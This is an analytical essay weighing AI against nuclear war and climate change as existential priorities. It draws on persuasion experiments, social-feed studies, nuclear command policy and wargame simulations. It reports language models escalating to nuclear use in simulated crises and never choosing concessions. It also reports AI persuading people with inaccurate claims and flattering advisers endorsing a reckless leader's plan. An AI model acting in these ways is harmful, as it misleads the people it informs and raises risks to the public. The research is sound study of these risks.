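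Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that nobody knows how many people there will be. If N is the future population in millions, the starting probability of being among the million most influential is

Σ (1/n) × Pr(N = n) = E(1/N)

which is the average of 1/N and not 1 divided by the average of N. The small values of N dominate this average. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, the starting probability is at least 1 in 77,000, more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure.

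This reply supports Ord's argument more than Karnofsky's. Living at a time of great danger becomes less surprising, because many possible futures have few people still to come. But if a locked-in civilisation fills the galaxy with people, N is enormous and the starting probability in that future is as low as MacAskill says.

Karnofsky argues instead that every view of humanity's position is strange. Even if settlement of the galaxy begins 100,000 years from now, people alive today will be among the very first people ever to live. If there will be a trillion trillion people, and we are among the first trillion, that is already a one-in-a-trillion coincidence. If the million most influential people are also among the first trillion, perhaps because early choices constrain later ones, the chance that we are among them is one in a million. Good evidence could overcome those odds. But someone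 who finds the original coincidence too great to believe might conclude instead that humanity will never fill the galaxy.

MacAskill's second argument is that influence has grown over time. A well-educated European in 1600 knew nothing about how long the future might be and held moral beliefs that now seem badly wrong. People in 1920 and 1970 were also less well placed than people today. If the trend continues, later generations will have more influence than this one.

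Mogensen objects that MacAskill does not clearly distinguish spending from investing. For instance, persuading people to become altruists counts as investing, but changing a society's values in other ways seems to count as spending. A simpler objection is that lock-in would end the trend. If one generation can fix the values of all later ones, its descendants will know more but have no power to act on that knowledge.

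These objections give little reason to rank climate change or nuclear war above AI. The claim that humanity's fate depends on avoiding a nuclear war this century also implies that the century is special, so a low starting probability would count against that claim too. MacAskill's arguments are mainly a reason to lower Karnofsky's estimates, especially the one-in-six probability he gives the stronger claim.

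### Survival and the value of what survives

MacAskill's later essay series, *Better Futures* (2025), gives more support to the emphasis on trajectory. He distinguishes raising the chance that humanity survives (S) from raising the value of the future if it does (F), measured as a share of the best that humanity could achieve. If extinction is worth nothing, the expected value of the future is S × F.

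Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%. The loss from possible extinction is then 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best possible value. The loss from surviving futures that fall short of the best is 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as large. This second loss is larger than the first whenever F is smaller than S. If both are 80%, the losses are equal.

MacAskill thinks F may be low because a free, rich and peaceful society could still lose most of the value through one moral mistake, such as creating trillions of digital beings and treating them as property. Someone who thinks freedom and plenty would achieve most of what matters will put F much higher. The disagreement is about values as much as forecasts, and better climate models or more capable AI would not settle it.

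His figures are also hard to reconcile with Ord's. If humanity is permanently limited to a future worth only 10% of the best possible one, it has lost most of its potential, which is by definition an existential catastrophe even if everyone is content. Anyone who accepts an F of 10% must either estimate existential risk at far above Ord's 1 in 6 or measure humanity's potential by a less demanding standard.

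The choice of F affects how much more AI matters than the other two causes. Suppose that removing all direct risk from climate change and nuclear war would raise S by 0.2 percentage points, about what Ord's estimates imply, and that better decisions about AI would raise F by one point. With S at 80% and F at 10%, removing the risks would gain 0.02% of the best possible value and better decisions about AI would gain 0.8%, forty times as much. With F at 80%, the AI decisions would still gain five times as much. But the one-point rise is an assumption. If people could raise F by only a fiftieth of a point, removing the risks from climate change and nuclear war would gain slightly more than the AI decisions with F at 10%, and ten times as much with F at 80%.

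## The argument that AI will shape what people read, watch and decide

Karnofsky's argument depends on AI that can do scientific research. AI could also influence humanity's future without doing research, by changing what people believe and choose. Search engines and social media feeds already select much of what people read, and chatbots now write some of it and give advice. AI mediation means AI selecting or writing the information people receive, or advising them on decisions.

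The argument that mediation makes AI more important than climate change or nuclear war has four premises:

1. AI will mediate a large share of the information and advice that people receive.
2. Mediation changes what people believe and decide.
3. These changes point in a consistent direction and do not cancel out across millions of people.
4. They reach the decisions on which catastrophes depend, such as whether a government goes to war.

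If all four are true, the chance of avoiding a nuclear war or a climate disaster depends partly on how AI systems behave. AI would then have a large removal measure even if its direct risk were small. It would also influence humanity's trajectory, because people's values would depend on the systems that inform and advise them.

MacAskill and Davidson (2026) give the fullest recent statement of the argument in *The importance of AI character*. They use "character" to mean a system's stable tendencies, such as how honest or obedient it is, including the effect of any instructions and filters a company adds to the underlying model. They expect AI to take part in almost all of the world's most important decisions by advising leaders, drafting laws, running organisations and producing news.

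One of MacAskill and Davidson's examples is Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 treated a missile warning as a false alarm even though protocol required him to report an attack. They think a report would very likely have led to full retaliation, though others doubt this. If an AI system had his job, the outcome would depend on whether its makers had trained it to follow protocol or to use judgement.

They also ask what would have happened if AI systems had been the closest advisers of Mikhail Gorbachev when he refused to hold the Soviet Union together by force, or of Winston Churchill when he refused to negotiate with Hitler in 1940. An adviser chooses which facts go into a briefing, which options to present and how hard to argue. But an adviser's influence has limits. Some of the people around Churchill did argue for negotiation, and he rejected their advice.

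The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes a broader version of the argument in his 2024 book *Nexus*. Unlike a printing press or a radio, AI can make decisions and create ideas by itself, so Harari regards it as a new member of the networks through which people share information. He also argues that Facebook's algorithms spread hatred of the Rohingya minority in Myanmar before the mass violence of 2017 because hateful posts kept people on the site, and that this did not require anyone at the company to want that result.

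### How many people get their information through AI

The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories for its 2026 digital news report. Weekly use of AI chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, according to the University of Oxford, where the institute is based. About one in six people under 35 used them for news each week, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. But weekly use did not rise in the United Kingdom or the United States, Press Gazette notes. If global use kept growing by three percentage points a year, it would reach 50% in about 13 years.

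Far more people still get news from other sources than from chatbots. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) puts the share at 54% for social media and video networks, 52% for television and 51% for news organisations' own websites and apps. Adding chatbots to social media and video networks raises the 54% only to 56%, so about four in five people who get news from a chatbot also get it from those networks.

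People who use chatbots for news usually read the summary without checking the sources. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 44% of active users trust AI-generated news and only 4% regularly click through to the original sources.

News is also only part of the information that reaches people through AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. AI writes a growing share of social media posts, users ask chatbots to settle public arguments, and political campaigns reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters.

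Algorithms already choose most of what people see on social media, so the first premise is true of how content is selected. It is not yet true of news that AI writes or explains. MacAskill and Davidson's claim about advice to leaders is a prediction, and the survey of news audiences provides no evidence for or against it.

### What a conversation with AI does to people's opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. In them, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

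When simply told to be as persuasive as possible, the models moved people by 8.3 points on average. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start.

Many people fear that AI will use personal data to tailor its arguments, but giving the models information about each participant added less than half a point to their persuasiveness on average in these experiments. Larger models were modestly more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. A company's training choices may therefore affect persuasiveness more than the amount of computing power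 it uses.

In 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared how well AI and skilled people persuade others. They recruited competitive debaters, including four world champions, and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. They also ran a tournament among more than a thousand members of the public to find the most persuasive. The best performers could win £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The table shows how much each group shifted people's agreement, compared with a chat about a non-political subject.

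| Persuader | Average change (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they still lost. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed. Before that, its replies had averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The AI therefore seems to have won by presenting many more claims in the same conversation.

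In a separate experiment, AI was also better than canvassers at raising money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while one with a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

The number of claims affected persuasion more than their accuracy did. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could hardly tell when a persuader was making inaccurate claims, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. In the 2025 experiments, 16% of the AI's claims on average were rated inaccurate in fact-checking, and 30% were under the most persuasive conditions. If audiences cannot filter out false claims, the accuracy of what they believe depends on the companies that build the AI systems and the people who give those systems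 instructions.

### Arguing with people who believe in conspiracies

Policy opinions may be easy to move because most people have thought little about them. Conspiracy theories are a harder test of AI persuasion. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published experiments in which AI argued with believers about conspiracy theories they had named, and belief fell substantially. The same team repeated the work with 2,193 American adults to find out which part of the conversation reduced belief (*Just the Facts*, 2026).

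In one of the new experiments, average belief in the theory fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a scale from 0 to 100 after people discussed it with AI. It fell by only 1.4 points among people who talked to AI about something unrelated. Of those who had leaned towards believing the theory, 23% leaned towards thinking it false after the conversation, compared with 1.5% after an unrelated chat. In the other experiment, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. Conversations that used evidence still lowered belief by about 8 points among people who called their theory very important to how they saw the world.

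The researchers then removed one feature at a time. Belief fell by similar amounts when they told participants that the AI would try to change their minds or presented the conversation as a debate. When they told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments, belief fell by only 3.8 points. These comparisons could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, so some of the other features may have had a small effect. There has not yet been an independent replication that would make the size of the effect more certain.

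When the researchers told the AI to inform people and not to persuade them, belief fell by 11.6 points, about as much as usual. This result is especially relevant to everyday chatbot use because it shows that an AI can change people's minds without being told to, as long as it gives them relevant evidence against what they believe.

### How long the changes last

Most of the effect on political opinions fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of it remained after one month. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, usually ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither AI nor canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation.

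A single conversation may be a poor guide to the effect of a chatbot that someone uses every day. Suppose a person has one persuasive conversation a month on the same subject, each adds 12.9 points, and 40% of the accumulated change survives to the next month. The change remaining just before each new conversation would settle at

12.9 × 0.4 / (1 − 0.4) = 8.6 points

This is more than four times what remained ten months after one conversation. But nobody has tested whether the effects add up this way. A person who has already heard the best arguments may not change their views much the second time.

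The experiments also leave out much of what limits persuasion in ordinary life. The researchers paid people to take part, and nobody argued the other side. Outside a survey, few people may want to discuss public policy with a machine for 15 minutes, and those who do may later hear the opposite view from a friend. The human persuaders were strangers, so the results don't show that AI is more persuasive than a person's doctor or brother. People who change their answers on a survey scale also don't always change their votes.

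These results support the second premise for short-term changes in opinion and small choices. There is much less evidence for lasting changes, and almost none for decisions in which people would lose something by being wrong.

### Experiments on social media feeds

AI systems that select what people see affect far more people than those that converse with them, and researchers can study their effects on real platforms. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed what some Facebook and Instagram users saw. One group saw posts in chronological order, while others saw fewer shared posts or fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on political attitudes.

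Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to alter the feeds of 1,256 people on X, formerly Twitter. An AI model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic acts, and the extension moved these posts down for some people and added more of them for others. After a week, people who saw fewer such posts felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt about 2.5 degrees colder. Changes of this size normally take about three years in the United States. The posts also affected how angry and sad people felt while reading, but that effect did not last.

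A longer experiment found a similar but slightly smaller change. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months. On average, the algorithms narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees. They reduced a broader index of hostility between the parties by 0.03 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The researchers found no effect on empathy, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

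The clearest evidence of a consistent political direction comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they assigned 4,965 American users of X to either the platform's algorithm or a chronological feed. After seven weeks, people who switched to the algorithm gave more conservative answers. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points more likely to view Ukraine's president negatively. Across all questions on policy and current events, their answers moved by 0.12 standard deviations, or from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Their party loyalty did not change.

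Switching the algorithm off had no such effect. The researchers say this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. This may also explain why the Meta experiments found no effect, since their participants had already used an algorithm for years. The University of St.Gallen adds that party identity may change too slowly for an experiment of a few weeks to detect.

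All these experiments compare people who live in the same society, so they miss any effect that reaches everyone. If an algorithm promotes angry posts, politicians may write angrier ones, and people will hear about them even if their own feeds are calm. Stray and colleagues expect a change to a whole platform to have a larger effect than their extension did, partly because writers would adapt to it. The effect of feeds on politics could therefore be much larger than the experiments suggest, but nobody has measured it.

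### Whether the effects cancel out

Persuasion by itself does not give AI much influence over history. If millions of conversations push people in random directions, the average opinion hardly moves. Suppose AI systems divide the population into n groups of equal size and push each group by s points in a direction independent of the others. The average opinion then typically moves by

s / √n

If the push is 2 points and there are 100 million groups, one for each person, the average moves by 0.0002 points. If there are only four groups, one for each of four leading AI companies, it moves by 1 point. The third premise therefore depends heavily on how many independent sources of influence there are. A few companies now build the most capable systems, and MacAskill and Davidson think a single company might be far ahead at the crucial time.

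The argument's proponents take seriously the objection that choices about AI character will matter little. On this view, competition would force companies to build what customers, governments and armies want. Users would also give instructions, ignore advice they disliked, and find ways around a system's refusals. AI advice might slightly change how a company divides its computing power between safety and capability, for example, but profits and its leaders' views would matter far more.

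MacAskill and Davidson reply that these constraints are loose. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok behave differently, and all have survived in the market. People also often give AI a task without knowing exactly what they want. For example, someone with weak opinions who asks how to vote would accept many kinds of answer. The persuasion experiments provide some support, since competition did not prevent OpenAI from releasing two quite different versions of GPT-4o. The later version was more persuasive, but the share of its claims that were accurate was about 13 percentage points lower.

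They also reply that some improvements would cost companies almost nothing. Constitutional crises are rare, so customers are unlikely to choose a chatbot for how it behaves in one, and a company can train it to behave well without losing sales. The experiment by Stray and colleagues shows that cheap improvements exist. The algorithms it tested reduced time on Facebook and Reddit by less than half a minute a day and slightly increased it on X. But the benefit was also small, and nobody has shown that a cheap change to an AI system can produce a large social benefit.

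A further reply appeals to path-dependence, in which early choices limit later ones. People who get used to AI that refuses to help with unethical acts may be horrified by a system that agrees, while people who get used to AI as a pure tool will see refusals as faults. Companies will then build what people have come to expect, and each generation of AI will help to train the next. The experiment on X found a small example, since the algorithm's effect on whom people followed continued after it was turned off. Whether early choices could have effects that last for centuries depends on whether lock-in is possible.

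The remaining reply is that it matters how the change happens. Once AI could help to overthrow governments, they will demand a say in how it behaves. If they do this in a hurry, one country might threaten war because it fears that another's AI will be used as a weapon against it. MacAskill and Davidson suggest working out acceptable rules in advance, with ways for rivals to check each other's compliance. Even if this reply is right, much of the objection holds, because powerful governments would still determine what AI is like. AI character would then matter mainly as a possible cause of conflict.

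Competition could also strengthen AI's influence. If customers prefer flattery, every company may build systems that flatter, and those systems would all influence society in the same way. AI would then change society a great deal, but no company could do much about it alone. If competition left only one possible kind of AI character, the choice of character would add nothing to AI's influence on humanity's long-run future.

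User instructions raise a different problem, because their effects can do harm even if they cancel out in the average. MacAskill and Davidson imagine a religious community that gives its members a chatbot designed to keep them in the faith. In one version, the chatbot encourages members to drop friends who disagree. If every community had such a chatbot, the country's average opinion might not change, but people would find it harder to change their minds or cooperate.

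### Newspapers, radio and television

Earlier media had consistent political effects, even though people could choose among several sources. *The Fox News Effect*, a 2007 paper by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan, compared American towns that had the conservative channel Fox News on cable by 2000 with towns that did not. It estimated that the channel raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. This would have been enough to decide the 2000 election, in which George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes.

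The consequences of earlier media were also hard to predict. Harari points out that printing spread a popular manual for hunting witches as well as scientific discoveries. Someone in 1500 who expected printing to change Europe would have been right, but could not have said whether it would make war more or less likely over the next two centuries. Similarly, it is much easier to argue that AI mediation will have large effects than to say whether it will raise or lower existential risk.

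Unlike a broadcaster, AI can have a different, private conversation with each person. When a television channel misleads its audience, journalists and rivals can watch the programme and respond. They cannot see what a chatbot told one voter, although they can test the same chatbot. AI can also answer objections, unlike a newspaper. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

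The amount of time people spend with a medium can matter more than how persuasive each minute is. A television viewer may watch for hours every day for decades. Until people spend comparable time with AI, an experiment in which AI is more persuasive does not show that it has more political influence than television.

### One voter and one head of government

The fourth premise is the hardest to test, because few decisions have much effect on the chance of a catastrophe. An ordinary voter has very little influence alone. If a tenth of voters ask AI for advice and 2% of those switch from one candidate to the other as a result, the advice changes 0.2% of all votes and moves the margin by 0.4 percentage points.

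If there is a 2% chance that the election is close enough for AI's advice to decide it, and the chance of nuclear war is one percentage point higher under one candidate than the other, the advice changes the chance of war by 0.02 percentage points. This assumes that AI favours the same candidate in most conversations. If it persuaded equal numbers of people to support each candidate, the effect would be close to zero.

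A head of government in a crisis has far more influence than voters do. Suppose a confrontation has a 5% chance of leading to nuclear war, and an AI adviser that suggests ways for both sides to back down reduces it to 4%. That reduction of one percentage point is fifty times as large as the effect through voters. If only one term of office in ten includes such a crisis, the expected effect is still five times as large. An adviser that encouraged a reckless leader could raise the risk by as much.

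MacAskill and Davidson describe a case of this kind, in which a head of state wants to seize part of an allied country and asks her AI chief of staff for a plan. A flattering system praises the idea and starts work, while another points out serious problems and asks her to reconsider. If she has already made up her mind, she can overrule or replace the second system, so the objection about user instructions applies here. The difference between the systems matters most if she is undecided, just as the advice about voting matters most to someone with weak opinions.

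The experiments provide little evidence about leaders, because the participants were members of the public who had no staff, secret intelligence or responsibility for the outcome. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0, so expertise may offer some protection. The conspiracy experiments suggest that strong convictions don't protect people completely, but a president who changes her mind about a war faces consequences that survey participants don't.

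AI could also affect a leader's decision through her advisers. Suppose three analysts each have a 1 in 10 chance of mistaking a false alarm for an attack. If they judge independently, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 1,000. If they all rely on the same AI system, which is wrong just as often, the chance is 1 in 10. Each analyst is as accurate as before, but the leader no longer gets independent opinions. This could happen even if the AI had no authority over weapons.

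### Harms that add up

AI mediation could also raise existential risk without changing any single decision of this kind. Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that AI need not become superhuman to make other catastrophes more likely. They describe how it could do so by changing the balance of power among states, companies and citizens, and the quality of the information people rely on. For example, a public that could not agree on basic facts might refuse a vaccine during an engineered pandemic and reject a treaty to limit warming.

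A factor that affects several hazards can outweigh any one of them by the removal measure, as the example of great-power war showed. AI mediation is probably such a factor, because almost every response to a catastrophe depends on shared information. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen only describe ways harm could occur, and we can't weigh these in the comparison until someone estimates how likely they are. AI could also be a security factor. For example, a system that talks people out of false beliefs about vaccines would make a pandemic easier to control.

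In her 2025 paper *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by superhuman AI, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption gradually weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived.

An invented example shows how modest harms could have such a large effect. Suppose a country depends on five institutions, such as its courts and hospitals, and collapses if at least three fail in the same crisis. If each has an independent 2% chance of failing, the chance of collapse is about 1 in 13,000. If AI raises each chance to 10%, the chance of collapse is about 1 in 120. A fivefold increase in the risk to each institution therefore makes collapse about 110 times as likely.

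The example assumes that AI weakens all five institutions and that nobody repairs them. Societies do respond to slow damage, and they have more time to respond than they would during a sudden takeover. A national collapse also doesn't necessarily become a permanent loss for humanity. Many countries would have to weaken together and then fail to recover for the risk from the accumulative route to be comparable to Ord's estimate of AI risk.

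It would also be hard to tell whether AI was responsible. The Reuters Institute found that trust in news had fallen to 37% in 2026, the lowest level since it began measuring in 2015. The decline began before people used chatbots for news, so chatbots cannot explain most of it. Social media algorithms may have contributed, but so may wars, the pandemic and the conduct of politicians and news organisations.

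## How AI changes the odds of nuclear war and severe climate change

AI can also change the risks from nuclear war and climate change without changing what the public believes, because armies and energy companies use it directly. It could affect the chance of nuclear war through warning and command systems, the time leaders have to decide, the search for hidden weapons, rivalry over AI itself, and the advice leaders get in a crisis. All five could raise the chance, and most could also lower it. If each raised it by 15%, it would roughly double, because 1.15⁵ is about 2.

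### Warning systems and the time to decide

A nuclear command system is the network of sensors, communications and people that a government uses to detect an attack and order a response. The US military plans to link its nuclear network to a joint command system in which AI sorts and analyses incoming information so that commanders can act faster, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Even if the AI could not launch weapons, it would influence what commanders believed was happening.

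*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) points out that AI might make early warning more accurate because it can analyze large amounts of data quickly. This could prevent false alarms like those of 1979 and 1983. But fewer false alarms do not always mean less danger, because people may trust a more accurate system too readily. Suppose an old system produces ten serious false alarms in a century, and leaders have a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching in response to each. The chance of a mistaken launch that century is about 1%. If AI cuts the number of false alarms to two but makes leaders ten times as likely to launch in response to each, the chance rises to about 2%.

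Hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones all shorten the warning before an attack, so leaders may have less time to check whether a warning is real. Some strategists therefore want automated retaliation, so that an enemy could not prevent a response by destroying the command system first. The Soviet Union built a system for this purpose, known as Dead Hand. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats it as a precedent for handing launch decisions to AI, and suggests that doing so might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. But the paper also says that AI might decide more rationally than people would.

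Automating nuclear retaliation could reduce the pressure to launch early, since a leader who is certain their country will strike back can wait to find out whether a warning is real. This benefit would disappear if the system could start a war by mistake, and nobody can test the system against a real attack.

### Finding hidden weapons

A government has a second-strike capability if it could still strike back after a surprise nuclear attack. Such a government has little reason to fire first, and its enemies have little reason to attack it. This capability depends heavily on submarines and mobile missiles that an enemy cannot find. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI could make these weapons much easier to locate, and that autonomous weapons could destroy them and their command centres very quickly.

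Suppose a country keeps four submarines at sea and an enemy has a 50% chance of locating each one, independently of the others. The chance of locating all four is 6%. If AI raises the chance for each submarine to 90%, the chance of locating all four is 66%. An attack would still be very risky, because the enemy would also have to destroy every submarine at nearly the same moment and deal with any missiles on land. But the country might not know how well its enemy could track the submarines, and it would have to plan for the possibility that all of them could be found.

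A nuclear power that fears AI could weaken its ability to retaliate might build more kinds of nuclear weapon or adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the incoming warheads land. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) describes both responses as possible. It adds that AI could make conventional weapons more effective against nuclear command systems. Even a country with no nuclear weapons could then threaten a nuclear power's ability to retaliate.

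The same ability to find weapons could make war less likely by helping governments verify treaties. Russia and the United States no longer have agreed limits or inspections, but AI that counts missile launchers in satellite images could reveal a build-up without inspectors on the ground. It could also show a nervous government that its rival is not preparing to attack. Whether AI reassures governments depends largely on which weapons it can find. Counting silos is reassuring, since both sides already know where they are. Tracking submarines makes it riskier for a government to hold off launching in a crisis, because it can no longer rely on its submarines staying hidden and surviving a first strike.

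### Rivalry over AI

Countries could also fight over AI. In one scenario from MacAskill and Davidson, a country six months behind a rival in AI threatens to attack the rival's data centres because its leaders fear that the rival will use AI to depose them.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of such a confrontation this century and a 5% chance that it would lead to full-scale nuclear war. This would add 0.5 percentage points to the chance of such a war, a tenth of Ord's 5% estimate. The threat makes most sense if AI causes explosive growth, since a six-month lead could then bring overwhelming power.

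A race could raise the risk even if nobody threatened a data centre. Governments that wanted to win would develop military AI faster, which could shorten the time for decisions in any later crisis. *Against racing to AGI* adds that they would have less time to calm existing disputes and negotiate agreements on nuclear weapons.

### How AI behaves in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test the advice route by putting language models in charge of imaginary countries. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of the same model run eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country could choose from 27 kinds of action, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, running ten simulations for each model in each of three starting situations: a calm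 world, an invasion and a cyberattack.

All five models showed some escalation, even in the calm world, and countries tended to build up their armed forces although they could have disarmed. Sudden jumps in escalation were hard to predict. Nuclear attacks made up about 7% of actions for an early version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to be safe and follow instructions, and the stated reason for one was "We have it! Let's use it." Among the other four models, which had that training, nuclear attacks made up at most about 0.2% of actions, and two of the four never used nuclear weapons.

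All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and Rivera and colleagues present their results as a proof of concept. One explanation they suggest, but did not test, is that the models may have learned from a biased sample, because scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they de-escalate.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a longer contest between two fictional nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced its intended action, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one without telling the other side.

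In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic attack on the other's homeland. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule made its choice more extreme. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when losing badly.

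Opponents responded to nuclear threats and strikes by reducing their own level of force only 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A government that tested such a system only in calm conditions could therefore misjudge how it would behave in an emergency. However, the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

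The rules of the game probably account for some of this aggression. Each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. Escalating therefore helped a model win, without the risk to cities and family that might deter a real leader. Twenty-one games are also too few for precise estimates, and Payne thinks newer models may behave differently.

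*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used simpler questions and many more of them. The researchers gave eight models 151 scenarios written by specialists, 76 of them about a crisis between states. Each model recommended an action from a fixed list and answered every question five times. The researchers also changed which country the model was advising and added sentences about the danger, which brought the total to about 380,000 answers.

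| Simulation | Models | What the researchers counted | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Four with safety training | Share of all actions | 0% to 0.2% |
| Rivera and colleagues | One without it | Share of all actions | About 7% |
| Payne | Three | Share of games with any tactical use | 95% |
| Jensen and colleagues | Eight | Share of answers in crisis scenarios | Under 2% |

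The gap between the 95% and the 2% is smaller than it looks, because a game contains many decisions. Payne's two-player games averaged about 16 turns, so each contained about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of the games would include it. Payne's scoring rules could explain the rest of the gap, as could the way each side's threats led the other to escalate. A real crisis also involves many decisions, but leaders can pause, telephone each other and offer compromises that the multiple-choice questions left out.

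In the answers that Jensen and colleagues collected, the models chose nuclear threats far more often than nuclear use. Threats made up 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% of the time when advising the United States, though some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies. Sentences describing a threat to the state's survival and raising the option of a strategic strike increased the rate for three models, by up to 8 percentage points.

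The answers were also inconsistent. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, it sometimes recommended a nuclear option and sometimes a non-nuclear one, so a leader who asked twice might get opposite advice. Consistency alone doesn't make the advice safe, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

None of these three experiments compared AI with human leaders, so they cannot show whether AI advice would make war more likely than the advice leaders get now. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier exercise, a conflict between the United States and China without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. The risk of war would probably rise if a government replaced cautious human advisers with such a model, but it might fall if the government used the model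 to look for mistakes in its own plans or for a compromise that both sides could accept.

### Promises to keep humans in control

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have all affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only Israel and North Korea are not on that list. India repeated its position in February 2026, according to its public broadcaster News On AIR (2026).

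SIPRI (2026) describes a US policy from 2022 that requires a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the requirement to the analysis that reaches the president, as well as the final order. A government that promised only human control over launch could let AI produce every assessment the decision was based on.

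Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* welcomes this statement but notes that it did not define how the commitment should work. Human control means little if a leader has only a few minutes to decide and no source of information other than the AI. The paper argues that leaders must at least know when an assessment comes from AI, be able to question it, and have the authority and time to ignore it.

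Nuclear-armed states have been less willing to support common rules. On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It calls on governments to adopt policies that keep such systems under human control and prevent them from initiating a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, reports that all nine nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution or abstained. The United States and Russia voted against it, while China abstained.

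The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, attributes the opposition to these states' wish to avoid commitments that could limit their strategy later. Research that Payne cites suggests another possible motive, which is that automated systems may make nuclear threats more credible by reducing human control.

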